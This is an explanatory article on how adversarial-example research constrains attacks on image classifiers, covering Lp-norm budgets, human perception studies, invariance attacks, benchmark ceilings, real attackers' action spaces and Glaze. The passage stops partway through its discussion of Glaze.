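# Realistic and perceptually meaningful constraints on adversarial perturbations: an open problem in machine learning robustness

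## What is an attack constraint, and why does a robustness claim need one?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. In most of the research, the input is an image and the model is a classifier, which assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and makes a slight alteration, called a perturbation. A robust model resists such alterations, so a claim of robustness depends on a rule about which alterations the attacker may make. This rule is called the attack constraint, and researchers have not agreed on what it should be.

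In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static to a photograph of a panda. To a person, the photograph looks unchanged. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence, according to the caption in a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, that reprints the picture. It labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

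Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images that they altered imperceptibly until a network classified them all as ostriches.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a mostly arithmetic explanation of why so faint a pattern matters. Suppose a model's score for "panda" is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the image. The attacker changes every number by a small amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. With n numbers and weights of average size m, the score falls by ε × m × n. Each number moves by at most ε, but the total effect can be large because there are many numbers and every change lowers the score. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

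### The parts of a robustness claim

A threat model is the set of assumptions a defence makes about its attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting malware classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals ("white-box") to seeing only its answers, or less. The attack constraint is one of the assumptions about capabilities.

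For a given input x, the constraint picks out a perturbation set, which we can write S(x): all the altered versions x′ that the attacker may use. Most papers define it by distance. An altered image is allowed if its distance from the original is no more than a budget, ε (epsilon), and the distance is usually an Lp norm. If δ₁, δ₂, … δₙ are the changes to the n numbers in the image, the norm is

(|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

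With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length, L2. As p grows without limit it approaches the largest single change, which is L-infinity.

For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so the model receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Image files normally store 256 brightness levels per value, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each number by up to eight levels. If the attacker changes every number by the full eight levels, the perturbation has an L2 length of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2.

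Another attacker, with an L2 budget of 12.2 and no other limit, can turn a 7-by-7 square from black to white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. This changes 147 numbers by 1 each, for an L2 length of about 12.1. The same change has an L-infinity size of 1, about 32 times the budget of 8/255. A budget can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is known.

The quantity that a defender wants to keep small is the worst-case loss:

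E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

In this formula, x is an input with correct label y, and x′ is an altered version of x from the perturbation set. The loss L grows as the model's output f(x′) gets further from y. The maximum selects the x′ with the highest loss, and E averages that loss over the inputs the model is likely to meet. The formula has no y′ because the altered image keeps the original's label, and much of the trouble with constraints comes from treating that label as correct.

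If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which some allowed change causes an error. Robust accuracy is 1 minus that share. It is always measured at a particular budget, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget instead of a single point.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The second figure is meaningless without that budget.

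### Searching the set, and training on what the search finds

Nobody can check a whole perturbation set. Even if the attacker changes brightness only in whole levels, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 options for each of the input's 150,528 numbers. Attackers instead use the model's gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, moving every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

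Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. After each one, it returns the image to the nearest point of the perturbation set, which for L-infinity means clipping any pixel value that has moved too far. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran this search from up to 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses were close together, which they took as evidence that the method finds nearly the highest loss that any gradient-based attack could reach.

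A failed search for errors is evidence of robustness, but it does not prove that the allowed set contains none. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. This has happened often. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than first reported. Evaluators now mostly run AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks.

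Adversarial training uses the same search for defense. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model and updates it to give the altered images their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on their adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or higher. Mądry and colleagues trained against the stronger multi-step attack and reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best results still come from adversarial training.

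Training a model to resist attacks tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 98 CIFAR-10 models averaged about 12 percentage points less accuracy on these images than the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points less than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. In return, the models resist the particular set of perturbations that the defender trained on. A badly chosen constraint therefore distorts the measurement of robustness and also leads people to build models that give up accuracy to resist the wrong perturbations.

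### Why some constraint is unavoidable

Without a constraint, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. The model would correctly answer "dog", but the evaluation would count this as an error because the new image inherits the label "cat". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this example to explain why image researchers adopted a distance limit as a stand-in for "still looks like the same thing".

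Without a constraint, S(x) contains every possible image, and any classifier that ever gives two different answers has a robust accuracy of zero. Only a classifier that gives every image the same answer can do better, and on ten equally common classes it scores 10%.

Carlini and colleagues write that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. It is impossible to falsify if the defender can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, and trivial to falsify if every input is allowed, because the dog picture then refutes it.

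In principle, an evaluator could let the attacker submit anything and pay people to label each submission. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) judged this too slow and expensive. It would be even less practical for adversarial training, which would need a new human label for every altered image in every round. A constraint therefore both describes an attacker and removes the need to ask a person what each altered image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training in 2014 as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points".

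Three demands follow, and every proposal in this field has to face them.

The constraint should match what attackers can do and want to do. A model can pass a test whose constraint is too tight and still fail against a real attack, while a constraint that is too loose penalizes the model for failures that no attacker could cause. For malware, Carlini and colleagues point out that the size of the change may not matter, as long as the altered program still does its damage.

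An attack constraint should allow only perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged. This has to hold for every input in the allowed set, because an attack searches for the worst case and will find any input whose correct label has changed. If the set includes inputs that belong to another class, adversarial training will also teach the model wrong labels, such as "cat" for some dogs.

The constraint should also be practical to compute with, for both attacker and defender. The attacker has to stay inside the set of allowed perturbations at every step of the search, and the defender has to run that search throughout training, so a rule that only a person can apply won't work. *Lecture 9* (2019), a set of course notes on adversarial examples, observes that returning to the set is easy for L2 and L-infinity and can be harder for other shapes.

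The demands conflict. Human judgement is about the best authority available on what a picture shows, but it is also the hardest thing to include in a search loop. The course notes express pessimism about ever meeting all the demands at once, and call finding the "correct" set of perturbations probably an ill-posed question.

### How the Lp norm became the default

The Lp norm was adopted because it met the third demand. It takes one line of code and works well with gradient-based optimization. The argument that it met the other two demands was always weaker, and different papers gave different reasons for it.

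Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, assuming that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues switched to L-infinity and argued that a classifier should not respond to a change too small for the image file to record. This argument works for their panda example, where ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. It does not cover their MNIST experiments, where ε was 0.25 and they noted that people can still read the digits. It also does not cover the ε of 8/255 that later became standard on CIFAR-10, which is eight recordable levels. Mądry and colleagues wrote that, for images, the set of allowed perturbations is chosen to capture perceptual similarity, and that better notions of similarity were an important direction for future work.

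Goodfellow's 2018 account drops perception almost entirely, and he called it a "common misconception" that the changes are meant to be imperceptible. He argued that the budget should be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the model can be tested on as many points as possible without new labelling. This criterion also favours L-infinity over L2. Among MNIST digits (excluding the 1s), the closest pair from different classes is 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise that leaves a 4 clearly a 4 measures 4.8. An L2 budget that allows the noise therefore also allows a change of digit. In L-infinity, the noise measures 0.3 and the nearest different digit is 0.76 away, so a budget can allow the noise without allowing a change of digit.

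Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote in 2018 that the 2014 paper was meant to use Lp-limited examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. This is a recollection from four years later, and the 2014 paper does not use the word "toy", though its remark about copied labels is consistent with that intention. By 2018 well over fifty papers were following the same rules, many of them presenting the result as security. The hoped-for general solution had not been found. The best defences optimised the Lp score directly and did not seem to work under other constraints.

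Researchers still use the toy problem of Lp-bounded perturbations. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines an adversarial perturbation by an Lp limit, and the four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were all adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Rando and colleagues list the toy problem among those that remain largely open after a decade.

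Carlini and colleagues offer the most careful defence of continuing to use the Lp threat model. They grant that it is highly limited and matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, so resisting those changes is at least a necessary step. This inference is sound when the realistic attacker could also make the small Lp change, as someone uploading an image file can. It is weaker when the attacker cannot adjust the model's input numbers one at a time, as is usual for someone disguising a program or holding a printed sign up to a camera.

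## Why are pixel norms a poor measure of what people see?

An Lp limit is a poor stand-in for human perception because two images can look alike but differ by more than the budget allows, or look different while staying within it. In the terms Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) use in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, closeness in the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity.

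### Images that look alike can be far apart

A 28 by 28 pixel image, the size of an MNIST digit, can be filled with vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). Shifting the image one pixel to the right, and moving the column that drops off the right edge round to the left, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 784 values change by 1, so the two images are √784 = 28 apart in L2 and 1 apart in L-infinity, the largest distances possible for images of this size. Yet a person who saw one after the other would see the same fine stripes, and would have to check the colour of the edge column to tell them apart. By comparison, the closest MNIST digits from different classes are 2.83 apart in L2, about a tenth of the distance between the striped images.

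A larger budget doesn't solve this. The shifted stripes are at the largest possible L2 distance, 28, so a budget that allows them allows every image.

The mismatch is less extreme for photographs, but still large. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that another team had slightly rotated and shifted, causing a network to classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The altered images were at least 15.83 from the originals in L2 and at least 0.87 in L-infinity. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity, so these harmless-looking changes were around thirty times larger than the budgets allow. A defender who trains only within those budgets never trains on such images.

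### Images that are close can look different

To test whether closeness in pixel norm is enough to make two images look alike, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 small images. They ran separate studies for L0 (the number of changed pixels), L2 and L-infinity. In each study, one group saw unaltered images. A second group saw adversarial versions that fooled a network but that the researchers expected people to label correctly. A third group saw versions that were about as close to the originals but were designed to mislead people as well as the network. The researchers reasoned that if separate groups gave an image and its altered version different labels, the two did not look alike. They used this test rather than asking people how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways.

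The L0 study used handwritten digits, and a team member made the misleading versions by hand in a photo editor. The other two studies used CIFAR-10, and a computer search made both sets of altered images with the same budget. For one set, the search favoured high scores on SSIM, a formula for how similar two images look, and for the other it favoured low scores. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

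| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered, meant to look the same | Altered, meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At an L2 distance of exactly 6, people recognised 89% of one set of images and 57% of the other. Recognition therefore depends heavily on which change the attacker makes, and the distance doesn't capture that. In the L0 study, people were also confident in their wrong answers, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, against 4.47 for unaltered digits.

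These budgets were large. An L-infinity change of 0.1 is about three times the now-usual 8/255, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that smaller budgets might not fool anyone, but added that they might also prevent attackers from finding any successful attack.

Labels are a coarse measure too, since people notice a change to an image long before it makes them label the image differently. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured directly when people notice a change. They recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. If perception followed an Lp norm, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph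 would have the same size in that norm.

One test by Sen and colleagues covers every value of p at once. If a perturbation changes s of an image's numbers, each by the same amount a, its Lp norm is a × s^(1/p). Two such perturbations with the same s then have the same norm exactly when they have the same a, whatever p is. If the norm measured what people see, people would start to notice both at the same a. The researchers changed 288 red values in a cat photograph, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change when each value differed by 62 brightness levels, and the change around the eyes at 37.

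An Lp norm takes no account of where a pixel is, so no choice of p can explain why the same change is easier to see in one part of an image than in another. Borji (2022) argues in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that an Lp norm gives every pixel equal weight, while people rely more on edges and on the parts of a picture that draw the eye.

The L3 norm came closer to the human data than any other measure Sen and colleagues tried, but it has not caught on. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) reports that researchers still regularly default to a p of 1, 2 or infinity, and often choose ε arbitrarily.

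### Budgets that change the right answer

If a researcher enlarges the budget to cover more harmless changes, the allowed set eventually includes images that no longer match their original label. Robust accuracy is still scored against that label, so a model that predicts it gets credit for a wrong answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) set out to produce such images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their invariance attacks alter an image so that the right answer changes but the model's answer does not. Familiar adversarial examples exploit the opposite error, in which the model is too sensitive and changes its answer when the right answer is still the same.

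The researchers started from 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit to look more like it within a limit on perturbation size. One of the researchers also made examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed in with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

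With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the handmade attacks on 26%. Raising the budget to 0.4 increased these rates to 37% and 88%. Under L0, the program succeeded on 55% of the digits, typically by changing about 26 of the 784 pixels.

These results weaken Goodfellow's case for using L-infinity on MNIST, which rested on the gap of 0.76 between the closest digits of different classes. That measurement compared only digits in the dataset, but an altered 3 doesn't have to match any 5 in the dataset for people to read it as a 5. At a budget of 0.4, the allowed sets around his closest pair overlap, because the image halfway between the two digits is 0.38 from each, and no model can give that image both labels.

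Defended models did worse on these attacks than an ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues looked at images that had been perturbed within a budget of 0.3 and that people had relabelled. An undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did.

They also attacked a defence with a mathematical proof. For at least 87% of the test digits, the proof guaranteed that the model would give the correct label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program made with this budget, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, its answers matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, and on many of these images the answer should have changed.

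Ordinary testing doesn't expose this fault, partly because MNIST digits are all centred and upright, so a model can do well with crude clues. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting bright pixels, which identifies 8s fairly well in MNIST, even under L-infinity noise of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained this way against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

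If a norm doesn't match perception, no budget can include every harmless change and exclude every change that makes people see another class. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see another class. Some harmless change to the same image will be larger than ε*. A model that is robust only up to ε* may fail on that harmless change, while a model that is robust beyond ε* must keep the old label on an image that people would relabel. In one of the paper's examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is an L2 change of 19, the same size as a noise pattern that nobody can see.

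The difficulty extends beyond norms. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with people about class is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a distance would put every image closer to images of its own class than to any others, so one could classify a picture by comparing it with one labelled example of each class. This result does not rule out distances that are right most of the time, or constraints that treat some directions of change as more dangerous than others, such as the projected displacement threat model, which limits movement towards other classes.

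### Invalid images in the standard benchmark

There is evidence that invariance attacks matter at 8/255, the budget researchers use for small colour photographs, as well as at the MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, which are roughly ten times larger. The main evidence comes from the models at the top of the leaderboard.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 scored 65.87%. In Bunzel's 2026 collection, whose newest models date from 2024, the top score is 75.28% and the average is 53.44%. Averages are lower on harder datasets, at 32.12% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 46.69% for ImageNet, even though its budget is only 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 model still gets about 25% of images wrong, but these may not all be mistakes that a good enough model would avoid.

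In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that some images altered within a pixel-norm limit no longer match their original labels. They trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 models and fitted curves for how accuracy on attacked images grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. Their best model reached 73.71%. The curves flattened near 90%, even for unlimited computing power and perfect training data.

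To find out why, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best model. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the picture now seemed to show another class. The rest did not clearly show any class.

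The invalid images made up 28% of the successful attacks and 7% of the whole test set. Excluding them raised the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set, close to where the curves had flattened. They assumed that people would correctly label every attacked image that the model did.

The exact count may not be reliable, because all three people were on the research team and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers a little independent support. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled a defended model with perturbations within 8/255. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the model, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. But there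 were only two images, and the audience chose from a short list of labels.

Invalid images probably become more common as models become more robust. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with a pattern that people ignore. A robust network resists most such patterns, so the attacks that still work are more likely to change what the picture shows. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite is consistent with this. It found that people are easier to fool with images made to attack a robust network than with images made to attack an ordinary one.

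A target of 100% therefore makes little sense for this benchmark, because a model could reach it only by still answering "horse" for pictures in which people no longer see a horse. If 727 is the right count, a model that always agreed with people could score at most about 92.7%. The true ceiling may be lower, because Bartoldson and colleagues checked only the images on which the attack had changed the model's answer. Where the model kept the original label, the allowed set may still contain images that people would relabel, and the benchmark counts keeping the original label on those images as robustness.

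Most of the shortfall is still real, because even with a ceiling of 92.7%, the best model on the list is more than 17 points short. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 to 20. Most images the network confidently classifies as cats look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the best remained far from human perception.

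### Is Lp robustness at least necessary?

Carlini and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, because they defend Lp robustness only as a minimum requirement. They argue that a model without it will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too.

This follows only if the attacker can use every image within the Lp budget, a set known as the norm ball. If the attacker can't use some images in the ball, the one that fools the model may be among them.

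An attacker using a printed sign can't produce every perturbation in the Lp ball, because the printer, the lighting and the lens all affect the pixel values the model receives. For malware, even fewer of the perturbations may be possible. Suppose a detector counts how many system functions a program calls, and an Lp attack fools it by raising the count from 12 to 12.3. No program makes 12.3 calls, so no attacker can exploit the weakness. Carlini and colleagues point out that research on adversarial examples often implicitly assumes that the attacker can set the model's input features directly, which may be difficult in malware detection and language.

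Lp scores can also mislead because they count images that an attacker could make but has no use for. Someone who needs a picture to keep showing a particular thing gains nothing if people can no longer see it. About 28% of the successful attacks on Bartoldson and colleagues' best model produced such images, so the Lp score exaggerated the danger even from an attacker who controls every pixel. A smaller perturbation budget would allow fewer of these images, but it would also exclude some changes that a real attacker might make.

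The word "almost" suggests that Carlini and colleagues meant an empirical pattern more than a logical rule, in which a model that breaks under tiny changes is probably fragile in other ways. This is plausible for undefended networks. The ordinary model on RobustBench correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and none under attack. It is much less clear that a defended model with 75% accuracy under attack is safer in practice than one with 70%, since the extra five points may come from images that no real attacker could make or would want.

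Treating Lp robustness as a step that every defence must take can also make models more vulnerable to other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist L-infinity changes smaller than 0.1, well below the budgets at which people relabelled digits, were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended models.

The case for small Lp budgets is stronger when security isn't the purpose. Carlini and colleagues list two other reasons to study adversarial examples. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a deliberate search may find it. The other is to measure how far machine vision is from human vision. Neither purpose requires a real attacker who could produce the image, but both require that the original label still be right, and at 8/255 it often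 isn't for the images that fool the best models.

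## What constraints do real attackers face?

A real attacker's limits depend on what the altered input still has to do and who will look at it. Gilmer and colleagues sorted these limits into five kinds, which they called action spaces, and looked for a real system to illustrate each. They found examples for all but the indistinguishable perturbation, which is the closest match to what most research on image perturbations assumes.

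| Action space | Who picks the starting input | What the attacker's input must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not the attacker | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Not the attacker | It still shows the same particular thing | Pirating a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | It seems genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant |
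| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It carries a certain kind of content, or still works | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid has to get past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. The pirate must show that particular match but can change the picture a great deal. The viewers are complicit and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already make such changes, sometimes by filming a television screen.

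In the voice assistant case, the attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, so that a device in someone's home unlocks a door or buys something. The sound must not make bystanders in the room suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues admitted that the example works only if someone is at home and the device does not confirm the order aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation has little reason to disguise the command.

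A spammer can send any words or pictures that deliver the advertisement, and often creates them from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face recognition camera, because nobody is watching.

In this scheme, an attacker's constraints depend mostly on two facts. One is whether the attacker has to start from a particular input. An Lp norm measures distance from an original, so it doesn't apply when a spammer designs a picture from scratch. The other is whether a person will see the result, and whose side that person is on. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people whose faces are on a list of those banned from a building. Their constraint depends on whether guards patrol the entrance, even though the classifier is the same either way. If there are guards, the group needs disguises that pass for real, uncovered faces. If not, they can wear anything that fools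 the camera.

The people who see an attacker's input can also be neutral, neither helping the attacker nor on guard against the attack. This is true of people who come across an intimate picture posted to harass its subject, though the attacker still needs the subject to stay recognisable.

*SoK* (2024), a later survey of what attackers know about their targets, keeps all five situations and adds a "distinguisher" to each. The distinguisher is a function that takes an input and returns one of two answers, with roughly human ability. This makes the observer an explicit part of the constraint but leaves open how to compute the observer's answer.

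### Stop signs and other cheap targets

The most common example in papers on small perturbations is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues asked why this attacker would be subtle. Anyone who can reach the sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle pattern takes skill to make and may fail on the car's actual system.

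Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs even without attackers, because signs blow over in the wind and some junctions never had one. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a sign classifier that resists imperceptible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

They found similar problems with other popular examples. A driver could in theory print a number plate that a traffic camera misreads, but the misreading may only lead to a check by a human reviewer, who can read the plate. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph stops both the camera and the reviewer from reading it. If a forged cheque fools only the bank's software, a teller will reverse the payment as soon as they look at the cheque. In each case the attacker does better with a method that also works on people.

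This argument doesn't rule out subtle attacks on signs, since an attacker might want the sign to keep looking normal so that nobody repairs it. But the sign only has to look normal enough that passing drivers don't report it, which is a much looser constraint than being indistinguishable from the original.

### The test set attack

Under the usual rules, the attacker receives a random image and may alter it slightly. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can often succeed without altering anything, by submitting ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which they called the test set attack. Every model that makes mistakes on ordinary images is vulnerable to it, and adversarial training tends to make those mistakes more common. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average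 to find an error, compared with about 19 for the ordinary model on RobustBench, which misclassifies 5.22%.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what happens when the attacker then submits the same mistake over and over. If the model's error rate on ordinary images is r, the attacker needs about 1/r tries to find an error. Out of m submissions in total, the share that the model gets wrong is then about

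(m − 1/r) / m.

If a model misclassifies 2% of ordinary images and an attacker makes 10,000 submissions, the attacker spends about 50 of them on the search and the model gets nearly all the rest wrong, for an overall error rate of 99.5%. To keep the overall rate to 5%, the model could misclassify only about one ordinary image in 10,000.

Whether an attacker can keep trying different inputs depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow gives the example of a person who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded building. This attacker risks arrest with each rejection and has to start from their own face. He compares this with someone trying to get a fake image past a detector of synthetic media, who can upload hundreds of candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones get through. If the aim is to damage a political cause, many different images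 would work, and only one has to succeed. Robust accuracy is usually averaged over random starting images, which makes it useful for assessing the first kind of attack but of very little use for the second.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs should count as making a system less secure, unless someone shows otherwise. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a section of the same paper. He argued that academic test sets rarely resemble the conditions in which models are deployed, and that the total number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find one, repeat it and reuse it on other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered image for each original, a tiny fraction of the model's possible inputs, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify that image.

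Goodfellow's proposal was to weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. The paper gives an example in which one defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The same sum for the two CIFAR-10 models above gives a much lower threshold. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. The ordinary model scores 94.78% on normal images and zero under attack, and the defended model scores 93.6% and 75.28%. The defended model comes out ahead when

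93.6(1 − p) + 75.28p > 94.78(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 1.5%. That is a good argument for the defended model, but only against an attacker who starts from random images and stays within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An attacker who can resubmit a known mistake beats both models almost every time. By 2019 Goodfellow had concluded that neither adversarial training nor a lower error rate would stop that attacker, and suggested models that keep changing after deployment.

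### A robust model without its norm

Gilmer and colleagues also tested how much norm robustness helps against an attacker who only has to preserve the content of an image. They used the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break this model within that limit, and none had succeeded. The digit corresponded to the person in the harasser's picture, so the attacker could change anything else as long as people could still clearly read the original digit.

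The researchers treated a pixel as background if it was more than two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, from any pixel brighter than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack could set background pixels to any values but could not change the digit or its immediate surroundings. The model's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

A cruder attack drew a line at a random angle across the image. It used no information about the model's weights, design or training data. It tried new lines until one worked, which took a median of 6 tries.

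Gilmer and colleagues were not surprised, because nobody had trained the model to resist such changes. More importantly, the changes were so large in any Lp norm that a budget wide enough to include them would also include images of other digits. Better defences against Lp attacks are therefore unlikely to help here. The experiment used one model on a very simple dataset, but that makes the failure worse, because separating a digit from a black background is about as easy as vision problems get.

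### Does any attack have to be indistinguishable?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case of an attacker who needs to make an undetectable change to an input. They found many who would benefit from subtlety, because a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may keep working longer. But if the subtle version fails, these attackers can make a more visible change or start from a different input.

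Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied directly in *AdVersarial*, using the example of software that blocks online advertisements by recognising their appearance. They called it a perfect fit for the usual threat model. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and study its internals. The network has to show the advertisements its clients have paid for, so it can't keep drawing new ones until one gets past the blocker. The user also shouldn't notice the attack. Tramèr and colleagues built attacks on seven visual detectors and reported success rates of 100%. One perturbation could work across many websites and advertisements.

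The example supports two of the three usual rules, that the attacker knows the model and that the attacker can't choose the input. It gives weaker support to the third. A user who sees the altered advertisement has never seen the original, so the advertisement only has to look normal. The advertiser does have the original and may object if the network visibly spoils it, but the limit then is how much spoiling the advertiser will accept.

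Artists who want to protect their work are a stronger example. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters a picture before the artist posts it online, so that an image generator later trained on it learns the wrong style. The artist is in the attacker's position, and whoever trains the generator is in the defender's. This attack differs from fooling a finished classifier because it affects the generator's training, but the artist faces the same problem of how much the picture can change.

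*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that first copies an artwork in a different style, such as Van Gogh's. The program then searches for a small change to the original that makes the image generator's feature extractor, which turns a picture into numbers, give nearly the same numbers for the changed original as for the restyled copy. The researchers limited the size of the change using LPIPS, a perceptual metric, instead of an Lp norm.

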